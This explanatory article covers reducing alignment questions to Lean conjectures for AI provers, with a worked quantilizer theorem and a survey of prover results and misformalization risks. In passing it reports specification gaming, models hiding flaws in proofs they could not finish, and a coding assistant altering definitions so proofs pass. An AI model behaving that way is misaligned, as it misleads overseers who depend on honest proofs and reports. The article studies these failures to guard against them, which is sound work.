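# Reducing alignment questions to formal conjectures for AI theorem provers

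## What does it mean to turn an alignment question into a formal conjecture?

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that do what their designers and users want, including what they didn't manage to write down. A system trained towards a written goal can score very well on that goal and still do badly on everything it left out. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects small cases of this. In one, a program playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners kept circling one spot to hit the same boost and never finished the race. In another, simulated creatures selected for speed grew large legs and fell over. Researchers worry about the same pattern in far more capable systems.

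Alignment researchers mostly argue about alignment questions in prose. Some theorists would like to state parts of these questions precisely enough for software to settle them. They do this by writing formal conjectures. A formal conjecture is an unproved claim in a formal language, with every term defined, so that a program can check any proposed proof or refutation.

### Statements, proofs and Lean

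A definition states what a term means. For example, a prime is a whole number above 1 that has no divisors except 1 and itself. A statement is a claim made with defined terms, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". Nobody has proved or refuted this statement, so it is a conjecture. A proof is a series of steps that each follow logically from definitions, axioms and earlier results, and a statement with a proof is a theorem. Most theorems have assumptions, like "above 2" in the example, and apply only when those assumptions hold.

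Mathematicians normally write proofs for human readers, who fill in the small steps. A proof assistant is software in which definitions, statements and proofs are all written as code, and the software checks every step. The most widely used is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. Lean users seldom spell out every inference. Instead they call tactics, small programs that construct parts of a proof. The result then goes to the kernel, a small part of Lean whose only function is to accept or reject finished proofs. According to the Lean reference manual, this is why a bug in a tactic does not threaten Lean's soundness.

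Anyone writing a conjecture in Lean can build on Mathlib, its shared library, where expert reviewers vet additions. In *Introduction to Mathlib*, Rothgang (2026) counts 285,000 theorems about 135,000 definitions as of August 2026, and notes that software generated many of them. A conjecture about probabilities can use Mathlib's definitions, but someone writing a conjecture about deception has to write new ones.

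Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which a user can type in place of a proof. Lean then checks that the statement makes sense as code and marks the proof as missing. A formal conjecture in Lean is usually a theorem that ends in `sorry`. A standard command reveals missing proofs by listing the axioms behind any theorem. A `sorry` shows up in the list even when it is in another result that the theorem depends on.

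An AI prover is an AI system that tries to replace the `sorry` with a proof. Its failed attempts don't make an accepted proof less trustworthy, because the kernel rejects invalid proofs. These systems have become strong. The Lean website reports that the AI company Anthropic has announced a Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. Autoformalization is a different task, in which an AI system translates ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. The translation can be a misformalization, a formal statement that differs in meaning from the original informal claim, and the kernel cannot detect this kind of error.

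### A worry becomes a theorem

The quantilizer is a good example because all the steps from worry to theorem fit on a page. The worry is that a strong optimizer, searching for the highest-scoring action, will find one that is extreme and harmful. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, proposed the quantilizer as a remedy in *Quantilizers* (2016). *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of her work, illustrates the worry with a system built to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

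Taylor's remedy is to stop short of the maximum. The system starts with a base distribution, which is a list of possible actions with a probability for each, such as how likely a human would be to take it. It ranks the actions by their score on the written goal, keeps the best fraction *q*, measured by probability, and draws one action at random from what is left. With *q* = 1 the system imitates the base distribution. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer restricted to actions the base distribution contains. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The choice is very likely to be safe even if nobody inspects the apples.

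The theorem puts a number on "very likely". Write D(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of the action, the harm that the written goal fails to count, and assume that it is never negative. Then:

1. Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. (The surviving actions have total base probability q, so dividing by q makes them add up to 1. The discarded ones get zero.)
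2. Q(a)·c(a) ≤ D(a)·c(a)/q, because c(a) is not negative.
3. Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a), by adding up over all actions.

The sum on the left is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's expected cost. So the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The bound is appealing mainly because it holds for every non-negative cost c, including costs the designer never thought of, so nobody needs to know what c is.

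Suppose *q* is 0.05 and an action drawn from the base distribution has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. The quantilizer's chance of causing one is then at most 20 times as high, or 20 in a million. It reaches that limit if all the harmful actions are in the best-scoring 5 per cent. A maximizer has no such limit, because it always takes the top-scoring action, even if that action has a base probability of one in a billion.

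The bound weakens quickly when the system takes more than one action. If a system quantilizes each action separately, harm may still depend on the whole sequence, as when five dull messages together spell out a password. Each step can multiply the probability of a harmful sequence by 20. Two steps give a factor of 400 and a risk of at most 4 in 10,000. Four give a factor of 160,000 and a limit of 16 per cent. Five give a factor of 3.2 million, so the theorem limits the probability of catastrophe to at most 3.2. Since no probability exceeds 1, this bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but too weak to exclude anything.

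A different proof technique would not remove the fault. Suppose the top-scoring 5 per cent at each step consists of a single action, and taking it all five times is the catastrophe. Under the base distribution the catastrophe happens about once in 3.2 million tries, but under the quantilizer it happens every time. Quantilizing whole five-step plans as single actions would bring the factor back to 20, but it needs a base distribution over whole plans and selects less sharply at each step. MIRI reported the weakness from the start. Taylor herself showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

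"When is it safe to quantilize step by step?" is therefore a fair research question but not yet a conjecture, because "safe" is undefined. One way to make it a conjecture is to assume that the steps are independent and that the total cost is a sum of non-negative terms, each depending on at most two of the five actions, and then claim that the expected cost is at most 1/q² = 400 times the base cost. A prover could attempt this claim, which is easy because the same three-line proof works for pairs of actions. The proof would not show whether real harms fit the assumption that each term depends on at most two actions.

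### The same theorem in Lean

In Lean the single-action theorem might look like this:

```lean
variable {A : Type*} [Fintype A]   -- a finite set of actions

structure IsQuantilizer (D Q U : A → ℝ) (q : ℝ) : Prop where
  nonneg : ∀ a, 0 ≤ Q a
  total  : ∑ a, Q a = 1
  cap    : ∀ a, Q a ≤ D a / q
  best   : ∀ a b, U a < U b → 0 < Q a → Q b = D b / q

theorem cost_bound {D Q U c : A → ℝ} {q : ℝ}
    (hQ : IsQuantilizer D Q U q) (hc : ∀ a, 0 ≤ c a) :
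    ∑ a, Q a * c a ≤ (∑ a, D a * c a) / q := by
  sorry
```

The first block is the definition. The lines `nonneg` and `total` make Q a probability distribution, and `cap` is step 1 of the derivation. The line `best` expresses the preference for high scores by requiring that, if the system ever takes action a, any action b with a higher score U already has the maximum probability that `cap` allows. The second block is the theorem. In it, `hc` is the assumption that costs are not negative, and `sorry` stands in for the proof.

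Writing the definition formally requires choices that the prose left open, such as how to treat ties. Suppose there are 100 equally likely actions, three of which score 10 and four of which score 9, and *q* is 0.05. The best five actions are the three 10s and any two of the 9s. Carey, following Taylor, orders tied actions arbitrarily, so two of the 9s get a probability of 20 per cent each and the other two get nothing. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shares the remainder in proportion to base probability, which gives all four 10 per cent. The Lean definition above permits either method. The cost bound holds in both cases, but if one of the 9s is the harmful action, the actual risk depends on how ties are treated.

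### Where the checking stops

Once an AI prover has replaced the `sorry` with a proof, the kernel can confirm that the theorem follows from the definitions. A machine checks only this step. People must separately judge how well the mathematics captures the alignment concern, how well the code captures the mathematics, and how well a real system fits the theorem, because even a correct proof doesn't settle any of these questions.

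The worry was about strong optimizers in general, but the theorem covers only one kind of agent, deliberately built to limit how hard it optimizes. The theorem also assumes that harm is never negative, and its guarantee depends heavily on that assumption. Carey instead let the part of the designer's wishes missing from the written goal count for or against an action without limit. Quantilizers with *q* below 1 then lose their guarantee, and only plain imitation keeps one. Such a case is plausible. If ordinary human actions carry large hidden harms and equally large hidden benefits, the two cancel out on average, but a quantilizer may multiply the harms by 20 and fail to keep the benefits.

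The gap between the mathematics and the code is easier to overlook. If two letters in the line `best` were swapped, so that it read `U b < U a`, the definition would describe an agent that draws from the *worst*-scoring 5 per cent of actions. The theorem would still be true, and the same proof would work, because it uses only `cap` and `hc`, not the scores. The proof would pass every automatic check, including the kernel's. The Lean reference manual separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. The strictest procedure it describes compares a submitted proof with a statement that someone wrote beforehand in a trusted file, and the manual still lists human error in that file among the remaining risks.

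This problem is worse when an AI system writes both the statement and the proof, because it can change the definitions to make the proof easier. A mathematician seeking funds on Manifund, a site where donors back individual projects, has occasionally seen the coding assistant Claude Code do this. The mathematician's project would formalize existing AI safety mathematics, including quantilizers. A human would write every definition and statement, and AI systems would write most of the proofs. This division of labour seems sensible when the statement is short and the proof is long, but someone still has to test whether the human's code matches the human's intent.

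The last gap is between the theorem and a real system. Modelling assumptions bridge it by linking the mathematical objects to actual machines and people, and no proof checker can test them. The quantilizer's main modelling assumption is that the base distribution is safe. Everything in the example depended on the figure of one in a million, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to find it. *Embedded Agency* leaves open the question of how to estimate it.

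Establishing a low base risk by observation takes many trials. If *n* trials produce no accidents, a standard rule of thumb puts the risk below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the risk is below one in a million would therefore take three million harmless demonstrations. The largest of Carey's three datasets had 3,835. Even if all of those had been harmless, the base risk could still have been about 1 in 1,300, and the upper limit on the risk from a quantilizer with *q* = 0.05 would be about 1.6 per cent. This calculation also assumes that the system will meet the same circumstances as the demonstrators did.

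A trained system may also not be a quantilizer at all. Carey trained neural networks to imitate the best-scoring human demonstrations in three simple games, and pointed out that the guarantee does not strictly apply to such a network, because it sees only samples from the base distribution and only approximates the distribution Q. The quantilizers beat the optimizers, which all exploited the written goal and did badly on the real one. The quantilizers' results against plain imitation were mixed. They did somewhat worse than imitation at video pinball, the one game whose hidden costs met the theorem's assumption. Their clear success, with *q* at 0.01, came in a hopping task that the guarantee did not cover. These results don't contradict the theorem, which only sets a lower limit on performance. But they give little support for relying on it in practice, and LessWrong's article *Quantilization*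 describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

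## Who proposes handing alignment conjectures to AI provers, and why?

The idea of giving alignment conjectures to AI provers comes mostly from forum posts, along with a personal essay and one small funding application. No large AI company or research institute seems to have started its own programme to do this.

An early version of this proposal came up before 2023, in an online argument about whether theorem proving could help make AI safe. A sceptic with a background in software verification doubted that anyone could prove even simple facts about large trained networks. A defender of theory replied that the useful theorems would be more general and would rest on assumptions about people and the physical world. Once people could state such a theorem, they might get the AI itself to prove it. The defender thought this could fail if the theorem was unprovable in practice, or if there was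 no safe way to train an AI to prove theorems. The sceptic agreed that stating theorems about very capable AI was necessary, but thought it nowhere near sufficient.

Donald Hobson, who has a mathematics degree from Cambridge, proposed a more detailed plan in March 2023 in *Squeezing foundations research assistance out of formal logic narrow AI*. People write definitions but not proofs. Defining a gradient requires defining limits, which requires defining the real numbers, and so on down to ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. The model trains by generating random well-formed statements in this vocabulary and trying to prove or refute them. Once people add definitions of computer programs, the model can attempt questions of the form "Will program X do Y?"

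Hobson wanted the model to do some of the inventing too. People would give it a toy problem and ask for short programs that solve it and have many short, provable theorems about them. To prevent the model from answering with trivial theorems, Hobson suggested discarding any that a version with a tenth of the parameters could prove. People would read the remaining programs and theorems for insight into how AI works, but would avoid running the programs with large amounts of computing power.

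Hobson expected that questioning such a model would be safe, because it would know little about human psychology or the hardware it ran on. He ran no experiment and didn't expect the plan to work the first time. Provers were weak then, and one reader replied that scores on a standard proving benchmark had hardly changed since 2019.

### The argument in steps

Around New Year 2025, an undergraduate posted *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, which makes the case most urgently. Many people in AI safety thought theoretical work was promising only if powerful AI was a long way off. The student thought theory might gain more from AI progress than any other kind of alignment research would.

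The argument starts with the claim that AI systems should get better at proving early. Reinforcement learning rewards a system's successful attempts, so something has to score each one. For formal proofs, the kernel can do this without a human grader, and a proof that merely looks convincing gets no reward. As evidence of progress, the student cited AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (with caveats) by writing proofs in Lean, and the large jump OpenAI's o3 model had made on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. But the kernel can't score how good a definition of deception is, so there is no similar reason to expect AI systems to become good at writing definitions early.

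In the second step, the student claimed that almost all models of the time hid or played down the flaws in proofs they couldn't complete, and that this would get harder to detect as the models improved. The student therefore wanted theorists to demand formal verification for every theoretical result, so that nobody would have to trust the system that wrote the proof.

Brando Miranda, a Stanford researcher who works on Lean proving and autoformalization, has since developed this second step into a general method. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) treats formal proof as a form of scalable oversight, a way for people to supervise AI work they could not check unaided. His example is Fermat's Last Theorem. Few people could audit the proof line by line, but the statement is short, so Lean's kernel can check the proof while a person checks that the Lean statement matches the informal one.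 He warns that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof. In a later addendum, he discusses OpenAI's May 2026 report that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Miranda says he doesn't understand the construction well enough to comment on the mathematics, and concludes that informal expert review will not keep up with such results.

Fermat's Last Theorem is an unusually favorable example, however. Its statement is short because it involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, which everyone defines the same way. A claim about deceptive AI would be short only after someone had defined deception, and the reader would have to check that definition too. Miranda accepts that people must understand the definitions and assumptions as well as the statement. He is also unusually optimistic about how much mathematics can express, and sees no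 reason in principle why it couldn't express even love. Theorists who find this implausible can still use the method on narrower questions.

Even a correct proof of the right statement may not help people understand why it is true. *The Plan*, a theoretical research agenda, predicts in its 2025 update that researchers will have to hand some work to AI if time is short. They would still be limited mostly by their own understanding, which they need to distinguish real progress from slop.

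Finally, the student expected a period when anyone could consult the equivalent of a brilliant PhD student on demand, while AI systems were still comparatively poor at planning long, open-ended projects. Asking good questions would then be the scarce skill. The student thought the field had two to three months to prepare, and asked theorists to agree on formal definitions for every field that theoretical alignment touches, without spending time on proofs of known theorems. The student also asked each researcher to prepare a bank of 100 to 1,000 questions, so that nobody would waste the first week or two after a strong prover's release wondering what to ask it.

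Some of this preparation would be worthwhile even if the provers were never built. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Petillo introduces Kosoy, an independent researcher who builds mathematical theories for safe AI, by noting that disagreements over imprecise questions become clashes of intuition. With exact definitions, the two sides can at least see where they disagree.

### The forecast and the missing vocabulary

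The two to three months ended in spring 2025. One reader had immediately objected that the period could last several years. Strong provers did come, though probably a year or more later than the student expected. The Lean website's list of milestones for 2026 includes a new Lean-verified proof about off-diagonal Ramsey numbers, which concern how large a network must be before certain patterns become unavoidable. OpenAI found the proof using ChatGPT 5.5 internally. The list also includes a proof of the densest way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions, which Math, Inc.'s system Gauss formalized in Lean.

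Hobson thought that asking a prover questions would be safe because it could do little besides prove theorems. That reason does not apply to ChatGPT 5.5, which is a general-purpose model, but the kernel can still check its proofs.

After a few weeks of learning Lean, the student reported that the question bank didn't exist yet "because the language to ask the questions doesn't exist yet". Lean users had not formalized most of the objects the questions would mention, including probabilistic networks, computational complexity (how much time or memory a problem requires) and Nash equilibria (sets of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone). The student started a project to formalize them, but it quickly became too much for one person, and the winter break ended.

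Suppose a theorist conjectures that no program running within a certain time limit can mislead a judge more than once in a hundred tries. Before defining "mislead", the theorist has to define formally what a program is, how to count its steps and how to treat randomness. If every theorist defines these separately, a theorem that uses one theorist's definition of the time limit doesn't automatically apply to another's. This is why the student wanted consensus on the definitions.

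The general-purpose part of this gap is closing. *CSLib* (2026) introduces a Lean library intended to cover all essential concepts in computer science. Its scope includes Turing machines (idealized computers) with limited time or memory, and proofs about the complexity of algorithms. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) presents a library for research on economics and computation, which includes the study of Nash equilibria.

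The formalization of machine learning theory is less mature. A developer who goes by GasStationManager (2026) is formalizing the theory in Lean and hopes the work will produce tools for verifying neural networks, partly for AI safety. In the same discussion, Eric Vergo described trying to import proofs that a standard training method converges. The library containing the proofs needed Lean 4.23.0, but another library that Vergo's project used was locked to 4.20.1. As a result, three or four claims that the proofs might have replaced remained axioms, which Lean accepts without proof.

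Alignment still seems to lack shared Lean definitions for its own concepts, such as deception or human oversight, and a large collection of formal questions. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes such a collection for mathematics, which is still growing and has 2,615 statements in Lean, including 1,029 open research conjectures. Contributors from Google DeepMind and several universities built it from active areas of mathematics, where most definitions were already settled. It has only slightly more open conjectures than the upper figure the student wanted from each alignment researcher, so the request was very ambitious, especially for a field that had yet to agree on its terms.

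### A small project with a detailed design

The mathematician seeking money on Manifund has the most concrete plan for filling the gap. *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean* lists possible material from Kosoy, the theorist John Wentworth, the organization LawZero and older MIRI work, including quantilizers and logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. Each theorem or conjecture would go through the same process:

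1. The mathematician writes a compressed article in ordinary mathematical language, with the definitions and statements but no proofs or intuitions, and notes where it differs from the source.
2. The mathematician then writes a Lean target file that follows the article closely. Apart from trivial cases, `sorry` stands in for every proof. The file also contains sanity-check lemmas, small extra claims that should hold if the definitions are right.
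3. AI systems write most of the proofs, in a separate solution file.
4. A tool called Comparator verifies that the solution file matches the statements in the target file.

A reader can then ignore the solution file, however long it is, but has to study the article and the target file. The reader can also run Comparator.

A sanity-check lemma could catch the two swapped letters that made the quantilizer draw from the worst-scoring actions. The lemma would state that a quantilizer's average score is at least that of the base distribution. If two equally likely actions score 0 and 1, and *q* is one half, the correct quantilizer always scores 1, above the base average of 0.5. The faulty one always scores 0, so the lemma is false and no prover can prove it. But sanity checks only catch mistakes that someone thought to test for. This lemma holds however the definition treats ties, so it would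 not alert anyone to that choice.

The Manifund mathematician sees no robust tool for checking that a formalization is faithful, and so insists that people write the statements. The mathematician also wants people to practise this before AI systems become more adversarial. In Garg's EconCSLib, by contrast, a language model writes the Lean code, and people verify, with a language model's help, that the formal statements match the paper. This is presumably faster, but it depends on people noticing subtle errors in code they did not write. If time allows, the Manifund mathematician would like to measure how well people spot malicious formalizations, with and without AI help. Another idea for later is a bounty programme that would pay for solutions to formal challenges after Comparator had checked them.

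The mathematician asked for at least $7,000, to fund two months' work, and at most $30,000, to fund six. In late July 2026 the project page still showed no bids, and the project does not appear to have published anything since. The lack of bids is weak evidence about whether the design would work. But the mathematician concedes in the application that theoretical AI safety lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs, and a donor could reasonably decide to spend the money elsewhere for that reason.

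### Neighbouring efforts

At least one person had already formalized an alignment theorem by hand. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) announced a Lean version of a theorem about debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. He called the theorem fairly simple and the work a fun exercise, and said the basic setting was now in place for follow-up results. Irving's work shows that a single researcher can build the vocabulary for one theorem, but the student was trying to build it for a whole field.

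AI systems might write much of that vocabulary themselves. They would write Tau Ceti, a planned Lean library of basic mathematics, while people control its roadmap. *There is no systematic pipeline*, a post by a director of the science non-profit BMUCO, instead sets out a plan to increase the number of human experts by training 15 to 20 graduate mathematicians in Bonn as Lean formalizers in May and June 2026. Neither effort would produce alignment conjectures unless someone directed it towards them. The newsletter *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* similarly warns that the venture capital flowing into Lean doesn't improve AI security by default.

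Bounties exist for precise alignment-related questions, though the best-funded example doesn't use Lean. *Predicting a network without running*, by the blogger jamesrahenry, describes the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, which offers more than $150,000 over two phases. Entrants receive a network with random weights and must estimate the average output of each of its 256 output neurons, with too little computing power to find the answer by running the network many times. The estimates can be scored automatically, but entrants don't have to prove anything.

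Public money in Britain funds work on related problems. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began its *Safeguarded AI* programme in 2024 to put AI to work in business- and safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, rather than to settle conjectures about alignment. The Alignment Project, run by the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), comes closer because it publishes lists of theoretical questions for researchers to work on. One group of questions treats the training of an AI system as a physical process. Researchers are asked to identify its "relevant coarse-grained variables", its stable states and how disturbances push it towards or away from those states. The answers could help developers predict when a model is likely to start scheming, but researchers must choose the variables before they can give these questions to a prover.

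## What can AI provers prove today?

By December 2026, AI provers had helped settle some of the best-known open questions in mathematics, including the Riemann Hypothesis, but they had failed at most of the open questions researchers gave them in controlled tests.

### The prover loop

Many of the strongest provers run a simple loop around a general-purpose language model. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, describe a version built at Meta. The model receives a Lean file that contains a statement and a `sorry`, and then:

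1. The model edits the file. It can first search Mathlib for useful theorems or try out a fragment of proof.
2. Lean compiles each edit and returns any errors, along with a list of what remains to be proved.
3. The model revises the proof, and submits the file when the proof looks complete.
4. A separate program checks the submission against the original statement. It rejects any leftover `sorry` or added axiom.
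5. After a rejection, a language model condenses the attempt into a summary of what worked, what failed and which theorems were useful. The prover then continues from the current file.

The loop ends when the checker accepts a proof or the budget runs out. In many cases the prover can also succeed by proving the statement false.

For example, a model proving the quantilizer theorem might start by multiplying both sides of Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q by the cost c(a). This step is valid only if c(a) is not negative, so Lean would list `0 ≤ c a` as still to be proved. The model could then supply `hc`, the assumption that costs are not negative. Harder theorems need far more rounds of feedback. Successful h1 runs took up to 95 hours of active work and produced proofs of up to 7,124 lines.

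### AlphaProof Nexus

Google DeepMind ran the first large test of this method on open problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., May 2026) reports that the company's system, AlphaProof Nexus, settled 9 of 353 open problems (3 per cent) associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. It also proved 44 of 492 open conjectures (9 per cent) from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database of number sequences.

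The Erdős problems cost a few hundred dollars each. The OEIS conjectures cost roughly $10 per success, according to an estimate the developers gave to Adamczewski (2026, *OEIS Open*).

In the full system, many copies of the language model work on a shared collection of partial proofs, other models rank these proofs for plausibility and novelty, and AlphaProof tries to fill the gaps. But when the researchers later tried their simplest agent, which had only the language model and Lean's feedback, it also proved all nine Erdős results, though it cost more on the hardest ones. The researchers attribute its success to better language models and Lean's feedback, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*.

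Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine statements belong to only seven problems, and that the system unambiguously resolved four of these. In one of the other three, it settled only a variant of the question. Bloom runs the website that catalogues the Erdős problems.

### How often provers fail

Later tests ran newer models, mostly in simple loops:

| Prover | Open questions | Settled | Reported by |
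|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus | 353 Erdős statements | 9 (3%) | Tsoukalas and colleagues |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 492 OEIS conjectures | 44 (9%) | Tsoukalas and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same 492 | 147 (30%) | Adamczewski |
| Claude Fable 5 | A random 100 of the 492 | 44 (44%) | Adamczewski |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in h1 | 236 from *Formal Conjectures* | 8 (3%) | Moalla and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68 hard Erdős conjectures | 2 (3%) | Adamczewski and Bloom |

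The large differences probably reflect how hard people had already tried to answer the questions. Most of the OEIS conjectures had likely received little attention, and for 47 per cent of them, the sequence's database entry lists no links or references. By contrast, Bloom chose the 68 Erdős conjectures because a human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none of the 68.

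Whether mathematicians have already solved a problem makes an even bigger difference. GPT-5.6 Sol in h1 proved 78 of 100 research problems that had informal solutions, compared with 8 of 236 open problems.

Spending more helps, but the gains are small. On the OEIS conjectures, a tenfold increase in spending raised the share solved by about ten percentage points. On the 68 Erdős conjectures, each attempt had a budget of $300, which works out to roughly $10,000 per success. When Adamczewski and Bloom gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts and larger budgets, its total rose from two to five, at a cost of over $220,000. They tried 56 of the remaining conjectures between two and five times each, and all 172 attempts failed.

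In one of the five successes, GPT-6 Astra refuted a conjecture that had been open since 1931 and that Erdős had called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, where *n* is the size of the set. The proof that no such fraction exists cost $405.

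Like the OEIS questions, a newly written alignment conjecture would be one that nobody had spent years on, which gives some reason to hope that AI provers could settle it with little effort. But the OEIS conjectures, like Fermat's Last Theorem, mostly concern whole numbers and elementary operations, so they may be a poor guide to conjectures about deception or oversight.

### The announcements of late 2026

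The most famous results came from outside these tests. Companies usually announce successes and not failures, so these results show what AI provers can do but give little idea of how often they succeed. The results also differ in how much people contributed.

In early September, Anthropic announced a Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform for it, the project took 11 days and produced 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. People occasionally commented on priorities, but Anthropic reports that they wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. The result shows that AI systems can formalize a large body of known mathematics largely by themselves, but not that they could have discovered the proof, which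 has been known since 1995.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A famous question is whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. OpenAI's agents produced a proof, with about 230,000 lines of Lean, that it can when an outside force acts on the fluid. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) points out that the proof does not cover the unforced version. Critics also disputed whether the formal statement matched the informal one, but in October a group of Lean experts saw little doubt that the solution was correct. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) adds that the version in ordinary mathematical language is mostly incomprehensible.

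It is hard to say how much of this result is due to the AI. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems, and they posted their own results on the same day. Their work built on a programme that two other mathematicians had started. A bitter dispute over credit followed. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof for the unforced equations, with about 600,000 lines of Lean. When Liu wrote later that month, nobody had independently checked the proof, and its numerical part was still unreleased.

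OpenAI's October release was much larger and less reliable. It contained 722 manuscripts by an internal model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. Even if every manuscript correctly solves a different problem, the model failed on more than 80 per cent of those it attempted. About half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Avigad and colleagues found that many of the informal proofs differed from their formal versions, sometimes significantly. They still describe the mathematics as astonishing and important.

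### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero. These points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it became one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics.

On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with Claude, made up of 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after confirming, among other things, that it proved Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis.

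This was joint work by an AI system and an unusually well-qualified person. Alpöge has a doctorate in mathematics from Princeton, and had told an interviewer after college that his dream was to solve this problem. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that the collaboration took about six weeks. Alpöge chose the general approach of adapting a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. The old proof relied on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge proposed replacing that technique with a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

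Alpöge writes that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". He admits that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his description of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Claude had done less well without this direction. Anthropic had earlier reported that Claude, when asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, failed but found a related result.

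By December no one had refuted the proof. James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner at Oxford, said that no human yet fully understood it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize.

Few people had expected the proof so soon. In October, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that people and AI might find it by 2050. Predictions about which well-posed problems will remain beyond AI provers therefore deserve little confidence.

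### What the successes have in common

In all of these cases, people had a precise question before the prover started, often decades before. Each question also had a definite answer, so a proof or a refutation would settle it. A failed search leaves the question open, as happened when the money for GPT-6 Astra's run on an Erdős conjecture ran out.

Mature libraries also helped. AlphaProof Nexus did best in areas where Mathlib is well developed, such as number theory and combinatorics. But the larger efforts show that a prover with enough resources can build much of what a library lacks. Mathlib is the only direct dependency of Alpöge's code, so the code's 17 million lines had to supply everything else the proof needed. The final theorem was stated entirely in Mathlib's vocabulary, so errors in the definitions Claude introduced could not change its meaning. If the statement of an alignment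 conjecture uses new definitions, errors in them could change what the conjecture means.

Some areas that alignment theorists use are also harder to formalize, including computational complexity, which many arguments about supervising powerful AI systems rely on. The Computational Complexity blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) suggests that formal proofs in this field are far longer than the human versions, which would explain why there are so few. One researcher who had formalized part of the field replied that his team's advice had been not to try, because it was too painful. Another commenter reported that recent AI-assisted work had succeeded, with formal proofs around 1,000 times as long as the originals. So formalization in this field seems possible, but very laborious.

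None of these results shows that AI provers can succeed where the definitions are unsettled. Even the Erdős problems needed some human interpretation. When a problem on the website was vague enough to be read in several ways, Bloom picked the reading he thought best captured its spirit.

The same difficulty arose when AlphaProof Nexus worked on Erdős problem 741, part of which asks about the "density" of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to the set. For some sets this share keeps fluctuating as one counts higher, so mathematicians also use upper and lower densities, the highest and lowest values that the share keeps returning close to. The system refuted the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density remains open. The answer therefore depended on which density Erdős meant, even though all three have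 precise definitions.

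## How can one tell that a formal statement says what was meant?

Each formal version of the density problem was at least a reasonable reading of what Erdős wrote. Other formal statements express something nobody would have asked. An early version of *Formal Conjectures*, the collection of problems in Lean, contained this definition:

```lean
/-- All coefficients of f are odd. -/
def HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
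  ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

The polynomial x² + 3x + 5 has the coefficients 1, 3 and 5, so it ought to qualify. But Mathlib gives a polynomial a coefficient for every power of x, and the unused ones are 0, which is even. No polynomial meets the definition, so any theorem that assumes it is trivially true, including this one:

```lean
theorem strange (f : Polynomial ℤ) (h : HasOddCoeffs f) :
    RiemannHypothesis := by
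  sorry
```

A prover could replace this `sorry` with a few lines of proof, because `h` is impossible and anything follows from an impossible assumption. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but it would establish nothing about the Riemann Hypothesis. The maintainers corrected the definition by restricting it to powers up to the polynomial's degree.

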